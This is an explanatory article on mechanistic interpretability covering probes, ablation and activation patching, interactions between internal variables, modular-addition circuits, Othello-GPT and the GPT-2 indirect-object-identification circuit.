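# Tracing how a neural network's internal variables interact to produce a particular output

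## Representations, interactions and the interventions that tell them apart

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate quantities, thousands of them in a small network and billions in a large one. Training, rather than a human designer, shapes these quantities. Interpretability is the field that tries to understand them, and mechanistic interpretability is the part of it that looks for mechanisms, meaning which quantities inside the network bring about a given behaviour and through what steps. Anyone who has a network's parameters can compute every intermediate quantity exactly for any input. Yet Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that a complete mathematical description of a language model as one enormous function would still not explain why the model behaves as it does in a specific context.

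Researchers can ask two questions about an internal variable, which may be a single number or a list of numbers. The first is what information it carries, such as whether someone who saw only its value could tell that the subject of the sentence is plural. The second is how it affects other variables, in this context, on the way to this output. A network can carry information that makes no difference to its output, and two variables can each matter only because the other is present. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) draw a related distinction between two approaches in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In concept-based interpretability, researchers start with a concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. In reverse engineering, they start with the parts and try to establish what each one does and how they interact.

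### What a transformer computes

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that depends on the token and its position. This vector starts a running sum at that position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back, so a late layer can directly read what the first layer wrote.

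Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A head computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. To work out what a position receives, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position it can access, then scales these scores and normalises them into weights that add up to one. These weights determine how much each position contributes. The head multiplies each value vector, which contains the information to be moved, by its weight and outputs the sum.

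An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

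Variables in a network interact at its non-linear steps. If the network only added up its inputs with fixed weights, each input's contribution would be independent of the others. In an MLP layer, the effect of one input on a neuron depends on whether the other inputs have already pushed the neuron's summed input above zero. In an attention head, a weight computed from a query and a key scales the contribution of each value vector.

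### What may count as an internal variable

An internal variable is any quantity that the network computes between input and output, so researchers have many to choose from. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options from coarse to fine. A network has few layers, so it is easy to test the output vector of every layer, but each vector encodes so much information that a finding about it explains little. A neuron, which is a single entry of a vector, is the smallest unit the architecture offers. However, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and so do attention heads.

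A common explanation is that networks hold more concepts than they have neurons. A concept then corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons of the form d = αa₁ + βa₂ + …, where a₁ and a₂ are the values of the neurons. The weights α and β are not part of the network, so the researcher has to find them. One way is to use labelled examples. Another, which needs no labels, is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a vector of neuron values as a sum of directions from a long learned list. It is trained to reconstruct the vector accurately while using only a few directions at a time. Researchers call these directions features. Many are active for one recognisable kind of input, and a well-known one responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

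Features are easier to name than neurons, but they never reconstruct the network's activations perfectly, and nobody has an independent list of the true features to check them against. Also, not everything a network represents lies along a single direction. For example, some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions.

### Reading information out

A representation is an internal variable, or a pattern across several, from which information about something can be read. Researchers usually test for one by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input, such as the tense of the main verb, from the variable's values. If the probe does well on sentences it has not seen, the variable carries that information.

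A probe may decode information from a network's activations that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use the word.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides of them. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed from BERT's vectors the directions that the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. Then they passed the cleaned vectors to the layer that predicts the word. As a control they removed the same number of directions at random. These are their results for four of the six properties, as percentages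 correct:

| Property | Commonest label | Probe | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.25 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| Named entities | 86.09 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 31.76 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Grammatical dependency | 11.44 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |

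A probe can detect quite well whether a word starts a phrase, yet removing that information does not hurt the model's performance. Removing part of speech lowers performance by about 32 points, far more than the random control does. Across all six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe did and how much the removal hurt, though six properties are few to judge a correlation by. The large drop in the dependency row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure removed so many directions (738, by their count) that random removal was nearly as destructive.

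The phrase result is also narrower than it may seem. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and only from the vectors that go into the final prediction, so an earlier layer may well have used phrase boundaries already. When the experimenters hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing phrase-start information lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.71% to 56.89%, compared with 57.46% for random removal.

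Unneeded information can enter a network through pretrained word vectors. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such model with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50% for chance. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors, which had been pretrained in another system. In a related comparison, the probe's accuracy on this design dropped from 82.48% to 61.4% when the word vectors started out random.

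Because of results like these, some writers require more of a representation than that information can be read from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three criteria from the philosopher Harding. The activations must carry the information, removing it must make the model perform worse, and it must be possible to make the model misidentify its input by inserting activations from a different input. A probe can test only the first criterion, so testing the other two requires changing something inside the network and observing the effect.

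### Changing a variable and watching the output

Every variable in a network depends on the input, so two of them can rise and fall together because the same words drive both. Suppose the activation along some direction is high whenever a prompt concerns France, and "Paris" is a likely output for the same prompts. That correlation would hold whether or not the direction influenced the output. An experimenter can test for influence by setting the activation along that direction by hand, so that it no longer depends on the prompt, and leaving the prompt unchanged. If the output then changes, the change must have come through the direction. This experiment takes a few lines of code in a neural network and is cleaner than those economists and doctors can usually run.

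The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a variable's contribution by overwriting its value. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists three replacement values: zero, the variable's average over a dataset, and its value on some other input. Zero has no special meaning for most variables, and an average can be a value that never occurs. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) gives the example of two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which they never reach. If the output then degrades badly, the cause may be the unusual value rather than the loss of information.

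Activation patching avoids much of this by taking the replacement from a real run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one component with its saved value, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the identity of the landmark matters.

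Such a map shows different components depending on the pair of prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate the components that deal with the language of the text. The map does not show components that behave the same way on both prompts, even if the output depends on them. In the Louvre experiment, these include any components that establish that the answer should be a place.

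The size of the change has a name from statistics. If m is a measurement of the output, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and z is the variable in question, then the indirect effect through z on input x is

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)),

where z₁ is the value that z takes by itself and "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes. The effect is indirect in the sense that z stands between the input and the output and passes the input's influence on.

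A direct effect is the part of one variable's influence on another that does not pass through any other variable in the chosen graph. Suppose that M always equals X, and that Y = 2X + 3M. Switching X from 1 to 0 lowers Y from 5 to 0. If the experimenter holds M at 1 during the switch, Y falls only to 3, so the direct effect of X is 2 and the other 3 passes through M. If the graph left out M, the whole 5 would count as direct. Path patching separates direct from indirect effects in real networks by confining a replacement to a single route between components.

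Effects along a route can also cancel. With Y = 3M − 3X, X affects M and M affects Y, yet switching X leaves Y unchanged. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved his life, but he would also have lived if there had been no boulder. So a chain of strong links in a network diagram is not by itself evidence that the start of the chain affects the end.

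### When the effect of one variable depends on another

In the loose sense an interaction is any effect of one internal variable on another. In the strict sense it is a joint effect of two variables that is not the sum of their separate effects. Take two variables A and B, each either on (1) or off (0), and write f(A, B) for the output. The interaction is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

Regrouping the terms gives [f(1,1) − f(0,1)] − [f(1,0) − f(0,0)], which is the effect of A when B is on minus the effect of A when B is off. If A has the same effect in both cases, the interaction is zero.

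All three rules in the table output 5 when A and B are both on and 0 when both are off. The middle columns show how much ablating variables lowers the output when both are on.

| Rule | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 2, B adds 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Both needed (AND) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Either suffices (OR) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

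Under the additive rule, we can treat the loss from ablating each variable as its share of the output. This fails under AND, because ablating either variable removes the whole output of 5, so the shares add up to 10. OR is worse for a researcher who ablates one variable at a time, since neither ablation changes the output and the explanation therefore omits both variables. Philosophers discuss the same problem using the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, but it seems wrong to say that neither broke it.

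Heimersheim and Nanda show that the direction of patching determines which of these structures an experiment can find. In what they call noising, a researcher starts from the run in which both variables are on and switches one off. In denoising, the researcher starts from the run in which both are off and switches one on. Noising finds both members of an AND pair but misses both members of an OR pair, and denoising does the reverse. This is because noising A measures the first bracket of the regrouped formula, while denoising A measures the second. The interaction is the difference between the two results, so a researcher needs both to know whether there is one. Real variables take more than two values, but the scheme still applies if 1 stands for a variable's value on one prompt and 0 for its value on the other.

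Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such structures in a trained language model, OpenAI's early GPT-2 small, on a task where it must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They searched for important connections once by noising and once by denoising. They classed connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive. Then they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the change in the output. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage. Removing two additive connections did clearly more damage than removing one.

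The check is not fully independent, because the sorting already relied on much the same kind of replacement, but the damage from removing two at once was new information. AND connections tended to join components with different jobs, as one would expect of parts that must work together. OR connections came almost entirely from components with the same job, which fits parts that can substitute for each other. It is unclear how common each kind is, because the proportions ranged from roughly equal numbers to a large majority of additive connections, depending on the search method.

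Additive structure may well be the usual case. Mueller judged in 2024 that when several causes in a network produce one effect, each generally adds a measurable amount, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. Researchers had, however, found something similar in backup components, which become active only after the component that normally does the job is ablated. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, this compensation is usually partial. In one study the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablated component looked less than a third as important as it was.

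An interaction can also be present in some contexts and absent in others. If a third variable C switches off the AND rule, the output is 5 when A and B are on and C is off, and 0 otherwise. The interaction between A and B is then 5 on prompts where C is off and 0 on prompts where C is on. If a dataset contains equal numbers of each kind of prompt, the average interaction is 2.5, which doesn't match the interaction on any single prompt. The parameters and the representations of A and B are the same in both contexts, and a probe would read either variable equally well in both.

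Trying every combination of variables is impractical because ten on-off variables already have 1,024 combinations, and networks have far more than ten variables. Methods for tracing interactions therefore usually cover only one prompt, or a narrow family of prompts, and a small set of candidate variables.

### What each kind of knowledge is good for

Someone who wants to detect a concept can often stop at the representation. A probe for phrase starts works at 85% whether or not BERT's last step uses them. Steering, which means pushing the output one way by adding or removing a direction, requires a little more, because changing a variable has no effect if nothing responds to it. But the experimenter can test for an effect without knowing how the change reaches the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a less exact explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees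 about its behaviour may require a more exact one. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues consider whole layers or groups of neurons good enough for a researcher who only wants to locate a phenomenon.

Without knowing the interactions, it is harder to explain a particular output or predict what a change to the network will do. Knowing that A and B are both present and easy to read is not enough to predict whether removing A will lower the output by 5, by 2, or not at all. Chen and colleagues outline a practical case, which they leave to future work, where one task relies on a connection and another task goes better without it. If the connection is half of an OR pair, an engineer can cut it and keep both abilities. If it is half of an AND pair, cutting it destroys what the pair did together, and probing either component would not have revealed this in advance.

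## Modular addition: similar representations, different computations

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. To add two numbers modulo 12, we add them as usual and subtract 12 if the total is 12 or more, so 7 + 8 gives 3, just as eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. A network must combine its two inputs to learn this, because either number alone gives no information about the answer. Researchers can also run a network on every possible input, because there are so few. The task has become a standard test of whether researchers can work out what a trained network computes, and they still disagree about the result.

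### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network receives three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and its answer is the number with the highest logit at the equals sign. It represents each token as a vector of 128 numbers and has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered those pairs perfectly but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking, and Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain it by finding out what the network had learned.

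They concluded that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles:

1. The embedding, which is the table of vectors for the tokens, places each number on a circle. It gives a the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 go around the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these coordinates to get the coordinates of the sum: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
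3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This is only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network does this at several frequencies at once and adds the results.

For example, 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. With k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210°, with coordinates (−0.87, −0.5), and 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87). The identities in step 2 give 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 for the cosine and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for the sine. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, the position of 3. In step 3, the score is 1 for c = 3, 0.87 for c = 2 and c = 4, and −1 for c = 9.

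The correct answer scores only 0.13 higher than its closest competitors, and with 113 numbers on the circle the margin would be less than 0.002. Adding scores from other frequencies widens the margin. With k = 5, each hour is a 150° turn, so neighbouring numbers land far apart. The answer 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 now score −0.87. When we add the scores from the two frequencies, 3 gets a total of 2 and no other candidate gets more than 1.

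The products in step 2 are interactions in the strict sense. Suppose one factor changes from x₀ to x₁ and the other from y₀ to y₁. The joint effect minus the separate effects is x₁y₁ − x₁y₀ − x₀y₁ + x₀y₀, which equals (x₁ − x₀)(y₁ − y₀), so it is non-zero whenever both factors change. The effect of changing one factor therefore depends on the value of the other. On the 12-hour clock, for example, the product cos(wa)cos(wb) equals cos(wa) when b is 0, −cos(wa) when b is 6, and 0 when b is 3.

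### Evidence for the circuit

Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that the embedding has sizeable components at only six frequencies. Later parts of the network use five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For each of the five, the output weights use two directions in the MLP activations, one for cos(w(a+b)) and one for sin(w(a+b)). The corresponding term explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance along each direction. At frequency 14, for example, the best fit to the cosine direction was 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), and the identity for cos(w(a+b)) requires the two coefficients to be equal. A formula with five adjustable weights, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the logits over all inputs and all answers.

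A close fit does not prove that the network uses the quantities in the formula, so they also made changes to the network and measured its loss (lower is better, and a network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would score about 4.7):

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
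| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Each of the formulas for the 433 neurons contains only sines and cosines of a and b at a single frequency, and products of two of these. Replacing the neurons with these formulas did not change the accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. These results are good evidence that the output depends almost entirely on the ten directions.

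To see when the circuit formed, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the logits of earlier versions of the network. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, this did more and more damage on the training pairs, even though the intact network's loss stayed flat on both the training and held-out pairs. The circuit was therefore forming long before accuracy jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely.

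### Averaging instead of multiplying

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One was standard, and the other had its attention fixed to give every position the same weight, so attention could only add the two vectors together, not multiply anything. Both kinds learned to place the numbers on circles. The standard network used roughly the algorithm described above, which they named the clock, while the network with uniform attention used a different one, which they named the pizza.

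The pizza algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The bracket is a direction at half the angle of the sum, and the factor in front depends on how far apart a and b are. On the 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 and 1 + 2 both equal 3. The midpoint of 7 and 8 is at 225°, and the midpoint of 1 and 2 is directly across the centre, at 45°. All pairs that add up to 3 have their midpoints on this line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza.

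The network has to double the angle to read off the answer, so that both ends of a line give the same result. It can do this approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two neurons that turn negative numbers into zero can together compute an absolute value. The midpoint of 7 and 8 is at (−0.68, −0.68), so the difference between the absolute values of its coordinates is 0. The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives 0.97 − 0 = 0.97. These two results give the point (0, 0.97), which is at 90°, so the answer is again 3. Zhong and colleagues observed similar circuits in trained networks, though with more terms.

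Averaging fails when the two points are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10. No later step can tell these pairs apart, because it receives the same point for both. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but the midpoints of nearly opposite pairs lie so close to the centre that a small error can move them into the wrong slice. The two algorithms therefore predict different logits:

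- clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The additional factor is 0.97 for 7 + 8, 0.26 for 5 + 10 and zero for opposite points. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of the uniform-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the network failed at the distances between the two numbers that the pizza formula predicts. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be closer together on another.

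### Two measures of the difference

Zhong and colleagues wanted to classify networks automatically, so they defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how sensitive a logit is to each of the two inputs. Write Q(a,b,c) for the logit of answer c, and E(a) and E(b) for the vectors of the inputs. The gradient of Q with respect to E(a) lists how fast the logit changes as each entry of E(a) increases. The measure is

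s = average over (a,b,c) of the cosine similarity between ∂Q/∂E(a) and ∂Q/∂E(b),

where a cosine similarity of 1 means that the two gradients point in the same direction. If the network only ever uses the sum of the two vectors, a change to one has the same effect as an equal change to the other, so s is 1. In a product, the sensitivity to one factor is the value of the other factor, so the gradients generally differ.

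Distance irrelevance measures how little the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b. It is

q = (average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with a − b = d) / (standard deviation among all pairs).

If the difference alone determines the correct logit, all pairs with the same difference have the same logit and q is 0. Values for pizzas typically lie between 0 and 0.4, and values for clocks between 0.4 and 1. These are the results for their two example networks:

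| | Uniform attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

They then trained networks with mixtures of uniform and learned attention. At a width of 128, the networks changed fairly abruptly from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention increased, and wider networks needed a larger share to change. Some networks seemed to use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out what those networks did.

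We therefore cannot tell how a network uses the circle just by finding it. A probe could read a and b from the embeddings of either example network, and a plot would show circles in both. To distinguish the two computations, we have to examine how the effect of one input on a logit depends on the other input.

### One algorithm or two

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping groups, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) examined each first-layer neuron's value before the non-linear step. In clocks, pizzas and plain MLP networks, they could approximate this value well by a sum of one wave in a and one in b, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where φ and ψ are constants for each neuron. Nanda and colleagues had fitted the neurons with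 products. McCracken and colleagues argue that their account explains how those products arise from neurons that can only add their inputs and replace negative totals with zero.

On this view, each neuron responds when the answer is in a particular group of regularly spaced numbers, and the network finds the number that is in all the groups. The paper compares this to the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be factored as 91 can. The network's groups therefore have blurred edges, and the theorem applies only approximately.

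McCracken and colleagues' claim is about overall strategy, which they compare to a search procedure that two programmers implement with different data structures. They accept that clock and pizza circuits may compute the same features in very different ways. In an appendix, they place the shared algorithm at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which concerns what problem a system solves rather than how. Their claim is stronger than that label suggests, since any two networks that add correctly solve the same problem. The shared strategy partly specifies how the networks add, but not which variables get multiplied or where.

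In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) took a clock network published by Zhong and colleagues and analysed the values fed into all the neurons of one frequency as a group. Two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same filled disc as the midpoints in a pizza, whereas a true clock would have produced a circle. The team then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which inputs activated each neuron most. The distributions for uniform and standard attention were very similar, and the team concluded that the pure clock does not arise naturally in training.

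They also suggest that all these networks compute one map, which takes a pair of points on circles to a single point on a circle:

(cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v) → (cos(u+v), sin(u+v)).

However, this is just modular addition in terms of angles. Any network that starts with circles and ends with the right point on a circle computes it, so agreement at this level shows little about mechanism. The disc finding is a stronger argument because it concerns an intermediate step where the two algorithms were supposed to differ.

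Even so, the two kinds of transformer had clearly different distributions of gradient symmetricity when Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed it over all inputs and answers. These distributions differed by 0.775, on a scale where the distributions of neuron activity differed by about 0.03. The measure did not separate every pair of networks, and those with standard attention covered a wide range. A few neurons in these networks also received a term in a+b directly, which suggests that attention had already done some weak multiplication before the MLP. It is probably better to think of clock and pizza as ends of a range than as two distinct kinds of network. Networks along that range would share a strategy and much of their geometry, but differ in how much the attention layer contributes to the interaction.

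The dispute does not change the lesson that similar representations can accompany different computations. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained MLPs that receive the two vectors side by side instead of added together. The inputs again lie on circles, but the first layer keeps the two angles separate instead of mapping them into a disc, and its neurons' activity hardly depends on the distance between a and b.

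### A board inside Othello-GPT

The same gap between a representation and its use appears in a larger network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, with no information about the board or the rules. Non-linear probes recovered the state of the board from its activations, but linear probes did poorly when discs were labelled black or white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, and a linear probe then reached 90.8% accuracy at the first layer and 99.5% at the last.

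Researchers have also shown that the network's representation of the board affects its output. When they edit the activations so that the probe decodes a different board, the network predicts moves that are legal on that board. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) achieved this almost perfectly with simple changes along the probe's directions. The board representation therefore passes the test that phrase boundaries in BERT failed, but the experiment doesn't explain how the network computes the board from the moves or uses it to predict the next one.

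*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from the summer of 2024, studies both steps in an 8-layer version with 25 million parameters. For the first step, it describes a rule that the first two layers apply. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is sometimes wrong, for instance when B4 belongs to the current player, and later layers then correct the error.

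For the second step, the study looked for neurons that detect the 1,036 arrangements of discs that each make a particular move legal. It found 610 neurons that each detect a group of these arrangements almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) above 0.99. Neurons in just three layers covered 75.2% of the arrangements at this standard, and 90.6% at a looser threshold of 0.9. Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5%, compared with a change of 0.03% for other squares. In the final layer, ablation raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%, so the neurons there suppress legal moves. The report suggests that this helps spread probability evenly over all legal moves, as the training data required.

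The 1.5% effect is small, though other neurons may be making up for the ablated one. The report's best guess is that the network combines many fallible local rules, although it does not rule out a compact algorithm alongside them. A reader commenting on the report suggests that the obvious algorithm, updating the board move by move, would not fit because it can take up to 60 sequential steps and the network has only eight layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later searched for local rules by training small decision trees on 6,000 games to predict from the board state when each neuron is active.

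## Choosing the right name in GPT-2: paths between attention heads

Unlike the networks for modular addition and Othello, which were each trained on one task, OpenAI's GPT-2 small was trained on ordinary web text. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", it continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of "gave", so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out which heads produce this answer and what they pass to one another. The circuit they found contains 26 of the 144 heads and has become a standard test case for methods that search for circuits.

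They measured performance by the logit difference, which for this sentence is

logit("Mary") − logit("John").

A model's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of its logits, so if the logit for "Mary" is d higher than the logit for "John", "Mary" is eᵈ times as probable. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates. The average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to a factor of about 35, and GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as recognising that a name should come next, doesn't change the difference.

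A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues argue that the circuit does roughly this.

### Patching a single path

Activation patching scores a node, because replacing one head's output changes the residual stream that every later component takes as input. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which heads affect which other heads, so they developed path patching, which scores a single connection.

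Suppose we want to know whether head 7.9 affects what head 9.9 looks for. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero.) We need a second prompt with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave an apple to". It repeats no name, so it has no right answer. The procedure is then:

1. Run the network on both prompts and save the output of every head.
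2. Run it on the original prompt again, but give head 7.9 its output from the second prompt and freeze every other head at its saved output from the original. Recompute the MLP layers as usual. Record the query that head 9.9 would compute from the resulting residual stream.
3. Run the original prompt once more and overwrite only head 9.9's query with the recorded one. Let everything after it run normally, and measure the change in the logit difference.

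Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks indirect routes from head 7.9 to head 9.9, such as one through a head in layer 8. In step 3, the changed query can affect the output by any route. The procedure therefore measures how head 7.9 affects the output through head 9.9's query alone. Wang and colleagues averaged such measurements over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

In GPT-2, heads 0.1 and 3.0 both influence a later group of heads by two routes, through the later heads' values and through their keys. The route through the values raises the logit difference, and the route through the keys lowers it. Activation patching on either head would measure only the net effect.

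The connections are direct in that they pass through no other attention heads, but they do pass through any MLP layers in between. Ablating the first MLP layer makes GPT-2 prefer the wrong name on average. Ablating any later MLP layer alone does little, but ablating all the later ones together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. Wang and colleagues did not find out what these layers contribute. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later developed the technique into a general formalism for claims about where in a network a behaviour is located.

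### Working backward from the output

Wang and colleagues began the search with the output as the receiver and tried each head as the sender. Replacing the direct contribution of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 at the last word, "to", lowered the logit difference sharply. On average, these heads give 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. To check whether the heads copy what they attend to, the researchers multiplied the vectors of many names by each head's weights and converted the results into logits. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers.

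Heads 10.7 and 11.10, called negative name movers, also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the loss in training when a prediction is wrong.

Wang and colleagues next looked for what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They repeated the search with the name movers' queries as the receiver and found heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which attend from "to" mostly to the second "John". When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads therefore suppress attention to the subject of the sentence, and the team named them S-inhibition heads.

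The S-inhibition heads get their information from the second "John", so the search continued with their values as the receiver. It found two kinds of head that act at that position. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Researchers already knew induction heads from repeated text, where they find what followed a word last time and predict it again. They rely on previous-token heads, which record at "went" that the preceding word was "John", so induction heads can match the second "John" to that record. In this circuit, the match marks where "John" occurred before instead of predicting "went".

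These are all 26 heads, in roughly the order in which they act:

| Class | Heads | Attention in the example | What the heads pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | from "went" to the first "John" | to induction heads: "John" came just before this word |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | from the second "John" to the first | to S-inhibition heads: this name occurred before, and where |
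| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | to S-inhibition heads: the same information |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from "to" to the second "John" | to name movers: avoid "John" and its earlier position |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from "to" to "Mary" | to the output: a higher logit for "Mary" |
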